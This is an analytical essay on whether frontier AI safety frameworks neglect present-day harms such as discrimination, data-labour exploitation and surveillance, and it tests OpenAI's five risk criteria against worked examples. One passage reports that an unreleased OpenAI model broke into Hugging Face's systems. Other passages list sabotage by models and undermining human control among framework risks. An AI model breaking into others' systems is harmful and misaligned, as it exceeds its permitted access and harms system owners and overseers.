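# The AI ethics critique of frontier safety frameworks: do they sideline present-day harms?

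## Safety frameworks and the critics' three claims

In a frontier safety framework, an AI company sets out which model abilities it would consider dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds one. Some companies call theirs a responsible scaling policy or a preparedness framework. These documents apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and deal mainly with catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large economic damage. Researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and working conditions around AI object that the companies have written rules for disasters that may never happen and hardly any for the harms their products already cause.

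### How a framework works

In most frameworks, the developer makes a conditional promise. It names a danger, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes how the harm would occur. It chooses tests that show how close a model is to having the dangerous ability. It also sets a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of that ability at which a particular safeguard must be in place. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguard is ready, the developer holds the model back.

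Anthropic's policy as it stood in December 2025 is one example. It is excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research nonprofit that first proposed such policies. A model reaches one of the policy's thresholds, CBRN-3, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, concerns help to a state programme that already employs experts. To find out where its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, checked how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open set of biology questions.

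When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company must secure its weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run, and restrict the released model so that users cannot get dangerous help from it. OpenAI has two thresholds. It may not release a model that reaches "High" until the safeguards are good enough, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development.

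Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the general logic using two kinds of measure. A key risk indicator stands in for the level of risk, and a key control indicator stands in for the strength of a safeguard. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must have reached its own, and a developer that cannot manage this should pause. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. They assess the companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. The team found phrases such as "may consider" at the points where a company would have to decide whether to stop. METR's tally is similarly uneven: nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds,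 and eight contain conditions for halting development.

METR proposed the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) lists the three that followed: OpenAI's in December 2023, Google DeepMind's in May 2024 and one from the start-up Magic in July 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

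Legislators have meanwhile built on safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one and, as Stelling and colleagues note, a developer risks a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its framework. In the European Union, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that asks for a framework. A company's choices about what to include in its framework and what to leave out have therefore begun to carry legal weight.

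### Who the critics are

The objection grew out of studies of systems already on sale. In "Gender Shades" (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis programs and found that they worked worst for darker-skinned women. In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major argued that large language models repeat the prejudices of the text they learn from, and that their fluency makes it tempting to see a mind behind the words. Gebru lost her job at Google in the dispute over that paper and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

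DAIR's best-known statement responded to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published in March 2023. The letter asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization" (reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). They also cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support, which dismayed its authors. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

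Three days after the letter, DAIR (2023) published a joint reply from the paper's authors. They named three ongoing harms that the signatories had not addressed: worker exploitation and mass data theft, an explosion of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages the supply of information, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarking, and wanted regulation that forces companies to disclose their training data and model architectures and holds builders accountable for their products' outputs. They also wanted a say for the people affected, such as workers traumatised by filtering model outputs and artists whose work companies had taken.

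None of this was about safety frameworks, since Anthropic published the first one about six months later. The dangers most common in the frameworks are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, which differ somewhat from the "powerful digital minds" mocked in DAIR's statement. Critics who apply the 2023 argument to the frameworks have to show that it still fits.

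Other institutions have come closer to doing so. The AI Now Institute in New York studies the power of the companies behind AI. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group that investigates automated decisions, set out its position in Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Two of the most important texts here come from Data & Society, a research institute in New York. Its policy director wrote an early warning, Chen (2023), *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, and its researcher Serena Oduro co-wrote Silva (2026), *Whose Safety?*, which challenges the frameworks directly.

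These critics hold different views of the technology. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies and argues that it serves to hide human labour and shift accountability. She also doubts companies' claims about capabilities, because these rest on scores from finite sets of test questions, with no theory of how the system produces its answers. If she is right, much of the testing behind a capability threshold measures less than it seems to, though her objection applies less to trials that compare people working with and without a model. Loi and colleagues say that they take long-term risks seriously, including those from highly capable models, but they reject artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, as the *sole* focus of policy.

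Technology optimists also attack talk of AI catastrophe, but because they want fewer rules, whereas DAIR and AlgorithmWatch want more rules for companies. The optimists' usual reference point is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), and the most militant of them call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc. Loi and colleagues group the optimists with longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions, because both groups look to an imagined future. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists e/acc as an identity separate from both the ethics and the safety communities.

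### Omission, priority, displacement

Critics often make three claims together, and each needs a different kind of evidence. The claim of *omission* is that companies have left present-day harms out of their frameworks. Silva states it most precisely, arguing that most frameworks have no trigger for discriminatory or racial harm, so no threshold obliges a company to act when its model performs worse for one racial group or puts Black users at a disadvantage in housing, employment or the criminal courts. METR's list of covered risks supports her, since only two of the twelve frameworks mention discrimination. NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale, which by Silva's account leads to mandatory review by an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers outputs that result in an illegal discriminatory outcome. Cohere also received the lowest mark from Stelling and colleagues, whose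 marks grade the management of catastrophic risk and give little credit for breadth.

Reading the frameworks settles much of the question, but it does not show whether the companies deal with the same harms elsewhere, for instance in their usage policies, or whether they had a good reason for drawing the line where they did. Each developer decides for itself how severe a harm must be for its framework to cover it. Alaga and colleagues concede that their own floor of 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in costs is somewhat arbitrary. The categories are also unlikely to widen by themselves, since Stelling and colleagues found that most companies score near zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified.

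Reading alone cannot settle *priority*, the claim that the risks in the frameworks are speculative or matter less than the ones outside them. "Speculative" is about probability. Loi and colleagues point out that when researchers ask AI scientists for the chance of human-level AI by 2030, they collect personal judgments, not frequencies like those from repeated coin tosses. If even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by a practically infinite number of future people, no present harm can outweigh it, so the comparison depends entirely on an uncertain estimate. Capability tests, trials of whether a model really helps a novice, and real-world incidents can provide evidence about how speculative a risk is. They provide less evidence about a risk such as loss of control, which has no long record, than about cyberattacks.

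"Matter less" is a claim about values, so evidence can settle less of it. Bristow and colleagues trace the dispute to two separate disagreements, one about how likely AI is to escape control and the other about whom to protect first. Safety researchers tend to prioritize the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to prioritize those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whom to protect first. Silva quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who believes that digital intelligence may replace humans as the apex intelligence and calls that a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. This reverse ranking also depends on both a probability estimate and a judgment about whom to protect first. Silva disputes the scale, since she counts anti-Blackness as a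 catastrophe in its own right. She and others also make an argument about the ideological roots of the safety movement, which bears more on motive than on probability.

*Displacement* is the causal claim that the frameworks' way of framing danger draws law, research and public attention away from harms happening now. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call it the distraction argument. On this view, talent, funding and attention are finite, so devoting them to unlikely catastrophes takes them from people AI already harms and delays those people's claims to justice. Testing this would require data on budgets, publications and bills over time, and some idea of how they would have looked without the interest in catastrophe. Growth in safety work alone would not show displacement. Silva found that safety papers multiplied at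 ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 while ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. Safety may have taken growth that ethics would otherwise have had, or it may have taken nothing from ethics.

Chen's version is subtler and harder to test. He was writing in November 2023, just after President Biden's executive order on AI, which did address harms in housing, work and education, so his complaint was not that these had been left out. He feared that the language of "safety" would turn demands about surveillance and workers' power into routine audits and reporting requirements. He compares this to the Truman administration's "right to safety", which, according to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, set out to protect Black Americans from mob violence and ended up modernising the police. To test his claim, one would look more at the remedies lawmakers choose than at the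 harms they mention. A company that added bias to its framework would not satisfy him, and might confirm his fear.

Someone may also accept the omission claim but reject the other two, reasoning that a fire code is not at fault for leaving out wages as long as someone else deals with them. The displacement claim could be true even if every danger in the frameworks were real.

### Why the labels are in dispute

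People often describe this dispute as near-term against long-term, or as ethics against safety. Bristow and colleagues object to all four terms. "Near-term" is inaccurate because bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and it can make those who work on them sound short-sighted. "Long-term" is inaccurate because failures to control AI systems may do serious harm within a decade, if they have not already, and it flatters people who apply it to themselves. Calling one side "ethics" overlooks that longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy. Reserving "safety" for the risk of extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety problem for the person it wrongly picks out. Bender goes further and rejects the idea of a "schism" as ahistorical.

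The word "safety" can have a broader meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has sections on labour market impacts and on AI-generated content and crime, as well as on biological weapons and loss of control. Silva deliberately used a narrower definition when she counted papers because that definition determines which risks trigger action in corporate frameworks.

The safety and ethics labels seem to divide researchers much less by what they write about than by whom they write with. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by vocabulary, using 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and looked at who wrote with whom. By their measure, 83% of collaborations stayed within one community or the other. Yet of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used both vocabularies. The 51% probably overstates the mixing, since a single keyword from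 the other list is enough to count an author as using both.

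## How a framework decides which harms count

Silva is right that most frameworks have no threshold that obliges the company to act on discrimination. Whether this is an oversight or a deliberate choice depends on how companies pick the dangers they measure, and OpenAI has published its method. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests for an ability before release and prepares safeguards against it if the ability creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI took these criteria partly from Meta's framework and introduced them in April 2025 with the second version of its own. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explains that it prioritizes risks meeting all five because it has to prepare for them in advance.

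### The five criteria

The most important of OpenAI's five criteria is that a harm be "severe," which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Three of the other four criteria refer back to this definition, so a harm below the threshold can hardly meet them either. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures address many smaller harms. But the definition counts only totals, so a loss that ruins a small minority can count for less than a slight loss spread across a whole economy. This is a problem for critics whose starting point is discrimination, because they care most about who bears the loss.

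OpenAI considers a risk plausible if it can trace a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. The five criteria don't include the likelihood of the harm, which OpenAI estimates later, when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI reasons that experience with released products is informative about existing risks, but that a company may also need strong safeguards against something that has never happened. Few people would want a developer to wait for the first AI-assisted epidemic before adding them. Still, the criteria exclude smaller harms that happen every day, even though an improbable disaster can meet them.

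To count as measurable, a risk needs tests that closely track a model's potential to cause the severe harm. Without them, nobody can tell when a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI applies this rule even to dangers it considers grave. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list, the Research Categories, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The company works on better tests for risks on that list. Social harms that are hard to measure don't qualify for it, because a Research Category must also have the potential for severe harm.

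A harm is "net new" if nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or by that kind of perpetrator, with tools like those available in 2021 and without frontier AI. OpenAI uses this criterion to isolate the risks that new models create. One objection is that it makes harms with a long history less likely to qualify. Employers discriminated before language models existed, so discrimination by a language model does not look new. OpenAI also applies the criterion generously to cyberattacks, since its High threshold includes models that would automate and scale up *existing* kinds of attack. Frontier models do much the same for the production of fake sexual images and propaganda, so applying the criterion consistently might mean counting those as net new too.

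The last criterion requires damage that people feel immediately or that nobody can feasibly repair. OpenAI gives no separate reason for it, but it fits the aim of preparing in advance, because a company can correct a repairable harm after it appears but cannot recall a released pathogen. The criterion is weak where a remedy exists but victims can't get it. An applicant rejected by a program, for example, rarely learns why and so has little basis for a lawsuit. A critic could argue that a harm has no feasible remedy if its victims cannot detect it, and that hidden discrimination should therefore count as irremediable.

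OpenAI applies the criteria itself. An internal committee of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the description of each danger. OpenAI draws on its own research and, where it thinks this appropriate, on academics, independent experts, the US government and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. "Independent experts" could include a specialist in employment discrimination, but OpenAI does not name civil-rights groups, unions or people affected by automated decisions as sources of advice. DAIR's demand that affected people have a say therefore applies to the choice of risks as much as to the design of products.

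### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI has since signalled that it will change the document. On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and a forthcoming model called Astra seemed to have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), added that OpenAI no longer thought the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, fitted the systems it was building. In its own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described the change more mildly, saying it would "evolve" the framework to connect its safeguards across training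 and deployment.

In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical. It declared Astra its first Critical model on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), using the same two conditions to define that level, and no new version of the framework seems to have appeared by late November. On 5 November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported the same rating for another model. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new procedures such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

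The changes OpenAI described in August and September affect when safeguards apply and add no new type of harm. The company now monitors its strongest models during training and internal testing as well as after release, and requires more evidence that a model behaves as intended before continuing a training run. The five criteria are also newer than the parts from 2023, so OpenAI may not consider them outdated. It revised its practice because its models had become more dangerous in a way the framework already covered, so critics have little reason to expect a longer list of harms.

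OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower threshold for harm. Its risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and published it on 28 May 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. On publishing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for dealing with the most serious risks.

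### Four harms against the criteria

OpenAI has ruled on two of the four harms in the table below. It tracks help with biological weapons, and it removed persuasion from the framework in 2025. The entries for hiring software and sexual images are based on the wording of the criteria and are open to argument. Most of the criteria depend on severity, so the rows for criteria other than severity are filled in as if the harm were already severe enough.

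| | Help with biological weapons | Biased hiring software | Sexual images of real people | Mass influence campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes, through trials and knowledge tests | Partly: the outcome also depends on the employer | Yes: testers can see whether a model produces them | Partly: changed opinions are easier to measure than changed elections |
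| Severe | Yes | No | Only if "grave injury" includes psychological injury | No, according to OpenAI |
| Net new | Yes, compared with 2021 | Doubtful: automated screening is older | Arguable: older, but now much cheaper and easier | Arguable, for the same reason |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | No, unless victims cannot find out | Yes: copies spread beyond recall | Unclear |
| Where it fails | Nowhere | Severity, and probably the last two criteria | Severity | Severity |

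Biased hiring software has the weakest case for inclusion in the framework. Even if its cost met the minimum, OpenAI could argue that the harm is not new and that courts can compensate the victims. A critic who wants it included therefore has to contest several criteria.

Sexual images come much closer to qualifying. A tester can check directly whether a model will undress a photograph of a named person, and no court order can remove every copy once the picture circulates. Whether the images qualify depends on the meaning of "grave injury", which OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not explain. If the term covers only bodily injury, they do not qualify. If it includes lasting psychological injury, a model that let users abuse several thousand people with such images would meet the definition with no change to its threshold.

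Whether influence campaigns count as a severe harm depends on which model one has in mind. OpenAI says that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that a wider response is needed but denied that this excused the company. He pointed to the Critical threshold in the framework's first version, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. A model that persuasive could clearly do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI judges biological risk by what a future model might enable. If it judged persuasion the same way, lack of severity would be a weak reason to leave it out, and the difficulty of measuring persuasion would be a better one. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI lists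 harmful manipulation as a risk but calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

### A worked example: biased hiring

An invented case shows how far a common harm can be from the floor. Suppose that employers use one model to screen 10 million job applicants a year, that it wrongly rejects 2% of them, and that each of these people loses $2,000 in wages before finding other work. The yearly loss is:

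10,000,000 × 0.02 × $2,000 = $400 million

"Hundreds of billions" must mean at least $200 billion, which is 500 times the $400 million loss. The loss averages $40 per applicant, so employers would have to screen 5 billion people a year to reach $200 billion, more than there are workers in the world. Even if the model wrongly rejected 10% of applicants and each lost $20,000, the yearly loss would be $20 billion, a tenth of the minimum.

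Even $400 million overstates the total economic damage. When an employer turns down a qualified applicant, it usually hires someone else, who earns the wages that the first person lost. The economy as a whole loses only what it costs to have a less suitable person in the job. Much of the damage from discrimination is therefore a transfer from one group to another, which barely affects a measure of total economic damage.

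Counting losses over several years somewhat strengthens the critics' case. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no time limit, and the harsher version of the example would reach $200 billion in ten years. But a loss that builds up over a decade is not instantaneous, and an employer can correct a faulty program at any point. The original loss of $400 million a year would reach the company's lower floor of $1 billion after two and a half years, but that floor requires the loss to arise from a single incident, and this one comes from two hundred thousand separate rejections a year.

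The argument from size can also take probability into account. A $200 billion disaster with a 0.2% chance of happening each year has an expected cost of $400 million a year, the same as the hiring loss. If such disasters are rarer than that, biased hiring costs more on average. But $200 billion is the bottom of the range, and OpenAI warns that a model able to help create a new pathogen could contribute to millions of deaths. At $10 million per life, near the figure US regulators use, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, and the break-even probability drops to 0.004% a year. Nobody can estimate the chance of such an event that precisely, so the comparison does little to show which harm costs more.

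Critics therefore need arguments that rest on something other than the total size of the harm. An argument from rights does not depend on the total, because a law against discrimination protects each applicant whether or not the victims' combined losses reach $200 billion. An argument from distribution depends on who the victims are. If all 200,000 wrongful rejections fell on a group that made up a tenth of the applicants, one in five members of that group would be wrongly rejected and nobody else would. Both arguments show that the harm is serious at a scale far below any catastrophe. They do not by themselves show that a capability threshold is the right instrument, since a threshold applies to a model as a whole, while a court or regulator can act on a single case.

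### Harm that accumulates

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh takes a different approach in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), accepting the concern with catastrophe but arguing that present-day harms can lead to it. She distinguishes decisive risk, in which a single abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system destroys or permanently cripples humanity, from accumulative risk. In the second type, smaller disruptions build up and weaken the institutions that would normally absorb them, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. Her scenario combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. If she is right, someone who cares only about existential risk still has a reason to care about present-day harms such as biased software.

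In the hiring example, losses of $400 million a year would take 500 years to add up to OpenAI's floor, so the harms would have to compound to reach it. Unfair rejections might lower incomes in some neighbourhoods, and people there might stop trusting employers and courts. They might then be more receptive to propaganda and help elect a government that does less to police hiring software. Each step is an empirical claim that could turn out false. Societies can also limit harm through lawsuits, newspapers, elections and competitors who sell better programs. Kasirzadeh describes a possible path to collapse, but to learn whether harms compound faster than societies can limit them, researchers would have to follow measures such as trust and job mobility for years and separate the effect of AI from everything else. Scenarios of a sudden loss of control have a similar weakness.

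A slow collapse meets some of OpenAI's criteria. It would be severe and irremediable, and Kasirzadeh gives a causal path to it. But it isn't measurable, because no test of a single model can show how much that model would weaken a society that already uses dozens of others. It is also doubtful that the harm is net new, because propaganda and unfair labour markets weakened institutions long before AI.

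OpenAI has accepted a structurally similar argument elsewhere, though. It tracks AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, even though this ability kills nobody directly. OpenAI describes the danger as a "hard-to-track" acceleration with consequences that are hard to predict, and worries that new risks would emerge faster than its oversight could handle. It includes some of its Research Categories because an ability that is harmless alone could undermine the safeguards against other dangers. So OpenAI counts the erosion of its own protective systems as a risk, while Kasirzadeh is concerned about the erosion of public ones.

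The best reply to the accumulation argument is practical. A company can see research speeding up in its own laboratory and halt it, but it cannot halt the combined effect of every company's products by holding back one model. If ten companies each contributed a tenth of the damage, all of them could stay below any threshold. Accumulation is therefore a better argument for regulators who watch whole markets than for a new category in one developer's framework. Some critics may not want the argument, because it makes an unfair rejection matter only as a contribution to a collapse that may never come. If society turned out to be robust, the argument would give no reason to care about the rejected applicant. Silva does not need it, since Silva already considers racial harm a catastrophe.

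### The lists in other frameworks

Other large developers list much the same dangers as OpenAI. Anthropic's list changes quickly, so its date matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and its online version history shows four other versions since February. The table's entry for Anthropic comes from *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The other five entries show the frameworks as they stood in December 2025, when METR compared them.

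| Company | Version | Main dangers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.0, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; high-stakes sabotage by a model; automated research and development |
| Google DeepMind | 3, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that could undermine human control |
| Meta | 1.1, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks |
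| Microsoft | February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research |
| xAI | August 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |

All six frameworks cover weapons, and none has a threshold for discrimination, surveillance or sexual images, although NVIDIA and Cohere include unlawful discrimination in their frameworks. The stated purposes are also narrow. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks, and Microsoft limits its own to national security and large-scale threats to public safety. Google DeepMind's manipulation category comes closest to covering a social harm, but it applies only to models that could cause harm on a severe scale by changing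 people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

The companies have borrowed from one another. OpenAI adapted its criteria from Meta's and modelled some of its reporting on Anthropic's. The six similar lists are therefore weaker evidence that the companies have chosen the right harms than six independent judgments would be, and a gap in an early framework could easily have passed into the later ones.

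People outside the AI ethics tradition have noticed the gap too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the frameworks give less emphasis to risks such as surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is not opposed to work on catastrophic risk, and he signed the 2023 letter, criticised by DAIR, that called for a pause. The report's finding is milder than Silva's, and it does not treat the frameworks' narrow scope as a reason to abandon them. But of the excluded harms, non-consensual intimate imagery comes closest to meeting OpenAI's own criteria, so its absence is harder to justify than that of biased hiring.

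## Bias, labour and surveillance, and why capability tests miss them

Even if OpenAI lowered its threshold for severe harm to a single victim, its tests would still miss much of what the AI ethics critics study, because the tests measure what a model can do. Whether a biased model hurts a job applicant also depends on which employer uses it, how far the recruiter trusts it and whether anyone checks the rejections. The people who label a model's training data may be harmed before the model exists. The critics object to the method as well as to the list of dangers, so adding dangers to the list would not resolve their objections.

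### Safety as a property of the whole system

This objection rests on the sociotechnical account of safety, which holds that a machine and the people and institutions around it cause harm together. Raji and Dobbe (2024) develop this account from real accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. News reports concentrated on the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. But Uber was testing the car on the road because it expected such failures, and it employed a safety driver to catch them. The driver was looking at a phone. Managers could check afterwards how their drivers had behaved but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board gave the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. A better test of the software might have exposed its failure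 to recognise the pedestrian, but not the driver's inattention or the managers' lack of oversight.

Raji and Dobbe took their categories from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), an influential research agenda whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. In that agenda, an accident happens when a designer has a goal in mind but the system produces harmful results the designer did not expect. Raji and Dobbe object that this assumes a benevolent designer. A firm may knowingly build a product that works against some people's interests, and the resulting harm is then not a malfunction.

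In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues propose testing AI systems at three layers, using misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, testers measure how often a model makes false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who the readers are and whether the application labels its output. At the systemic layer, they look at public trust in the media and whether institutions exist that can correct errors. The team calls capability tests "critical, but insufficient". They collected every evaluation of this kind that they knew of up to October 2023, and found that most tested capability and few tested the other two layers. The whole team worked at Google DeepMind, which published a framework built on capability thresholds seven months later.

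Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, takes a harder line. He draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that deals with hazards in software-controlled machinery, and argues that only a whole system, including its operators, its users and the aims of the organisation running it, can be safe or unsafe. A model by itself would be neither, and Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) reaches a similar view from past disasters. It recommends senior safety staff, rewards for habitual doubters inside a company and honest reviews after near misses, and says these measures should improve safety without ever solving it.

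The account fits some dangers better than others. Developers who test for help with biological weapons can assume that at least one of their millions of users has bad intentions, so the model's ability is a reasonable proxy for the danger. Some of their tests also go beyond the capability layer, since a trial that compares novices working with and without a model measures what people do with it. The same reasoning doesn't work for the unfair rejection of job applicants, because that harm depends on how large numbers of ordinary employers behave.

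### A test for dialect prejudice

Some bias is in the model itself, though, and researchers can measure it before anyone uses the model. Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King did this in "AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" (2024), which Silva cites as evidence of anti-Black harm. They took about two thousand social media posts in African American English, paired each with a Standard American English version that had the same meaning, and had five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, judge the writer of each version. The prompts never mentioned race, so a difference between the two judgments had to come from the dialect.

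The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an invented criminal trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted on average 68.7% of the defendants who spoke African American English and 62.1% of the others. In an invented murder case, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the African American English speakers and 22.8% of the others. When the prompts mentioned African Americans openly, the models described them much more favourably. Training on human feedback, a standard way of making models more polite, did not remove the hidden prejudice and could widen the gap between hidden and open prejudice.

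It is hard to say what threshold would have caught this. One candidate comes from US employment law, where regulators have long treated a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. If success in the invented trial means acquittal, the comparison is:

(100 − 68.7) ÷ (100 − 62.1) = 31.3 ÷ 37.9 = 0.83

The models narrowly pass by one set of figures. By the other, they are about 21% more likely to sentence a defendant to death if the defendant speaks African American English, a disparity no court could accept. A bias threshold can't be applied until someone has chosen which outcome to measure, which groups to compare and how large a gap to tolerate, and choices that suit a court may not suit a hospital.

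Capability thresholds are also based on the assumption that danger grows with ability, which does not reliably hold for bias. In the dialect study, larger models showed less open prejudice but more hidden prejudice. A developer could still refuse to release a model that fails a dialect test, but that would be a quality standard, like a limit on contaminants in food, and it would catch only the prejudices somebody had thought to test for. Weidinger and colleagues found 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, but several of those on discrimination covered only skin colour or binary gender, so a model could pass all of them and still rate people lower for their dialect.

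The study's trials are fictional and its models are several generations old, so its percentages are weak evidence of how much harm current products do. To learn how often people miss out on jobs because of their dialect, researchers would need to study employers who use a model to sort applicants, including what their recruiters do with its scores. That work belongs to the second and third layers, and no developer can do it alone before release.

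### Data work and lost jobs

Model tests are even less able to detect the treatment of data workers. Marsh's *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for AlgorithmWatch just after the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, gives the example of workers in Kenya who earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling toxic and sometimes traumatising text for ChatGPT. Billy Perrigo had reported those rates in *Time* in January 2023. OpenAI was paying the contractor, Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work, which involved reading descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture. Sama replied that the fee also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and team leaders. The work took place in 2021 and 2022, so the figures are better evidence of how the harm arises than of what data workers earn today.

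Raji and Dobbe call damage like this a harm of production, which comes from the inputs a company needs to make a model, such as labelled data, photographs of faces and electricity. If two companies made identical models, but one paid its labellers well and gave them counselling and the other did neither, every test in every framework would give the two models the same score. A threshold would also come too late for many labellers, who finish their work before the developer has a model to test. Weidinger and colleagues suggest surveys and interviews with annotators, which would reveal the harm because they examine the employer instead of the model.

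A safety policy can even create more of this work. The Kenyan workers were helping to build a filter to keep violent and abusive text away from ChatGPT's users. A developer whose framework requires stronger filters may need more labelled examples of the worst material, unless another model can write and label them.

Unlike data work, job displacement happens after release, and capability tests do reveal something about it. In "GPTs are GPTs" (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues compared the abilities of language models with the tasks that make up US occupations. They estimated that about 80% of workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. Weidinger and colleagues cite that study as an example of evaluation at the systemic layer. But this exposure does not determine who will lose their job. An employer can use the same model to cut staff or to get more done with existing staff,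 customers may buy more of a service once it becomes cheaper, and a union agreement may settle who goes first.

Unlike biased hiring, job displacement could plausibly reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. If four million people, about one US worker in forty, each lost a year's wages of $50,000, the loss would be $200 billion. OpenAI could object that this too is largely a transfer, because employers save the wages that workers lose, and that governments have remedies such as unemployment insurance. Both objections are reasonable, but they don't settle who receives the savings, which matters greatly to displaced workers.

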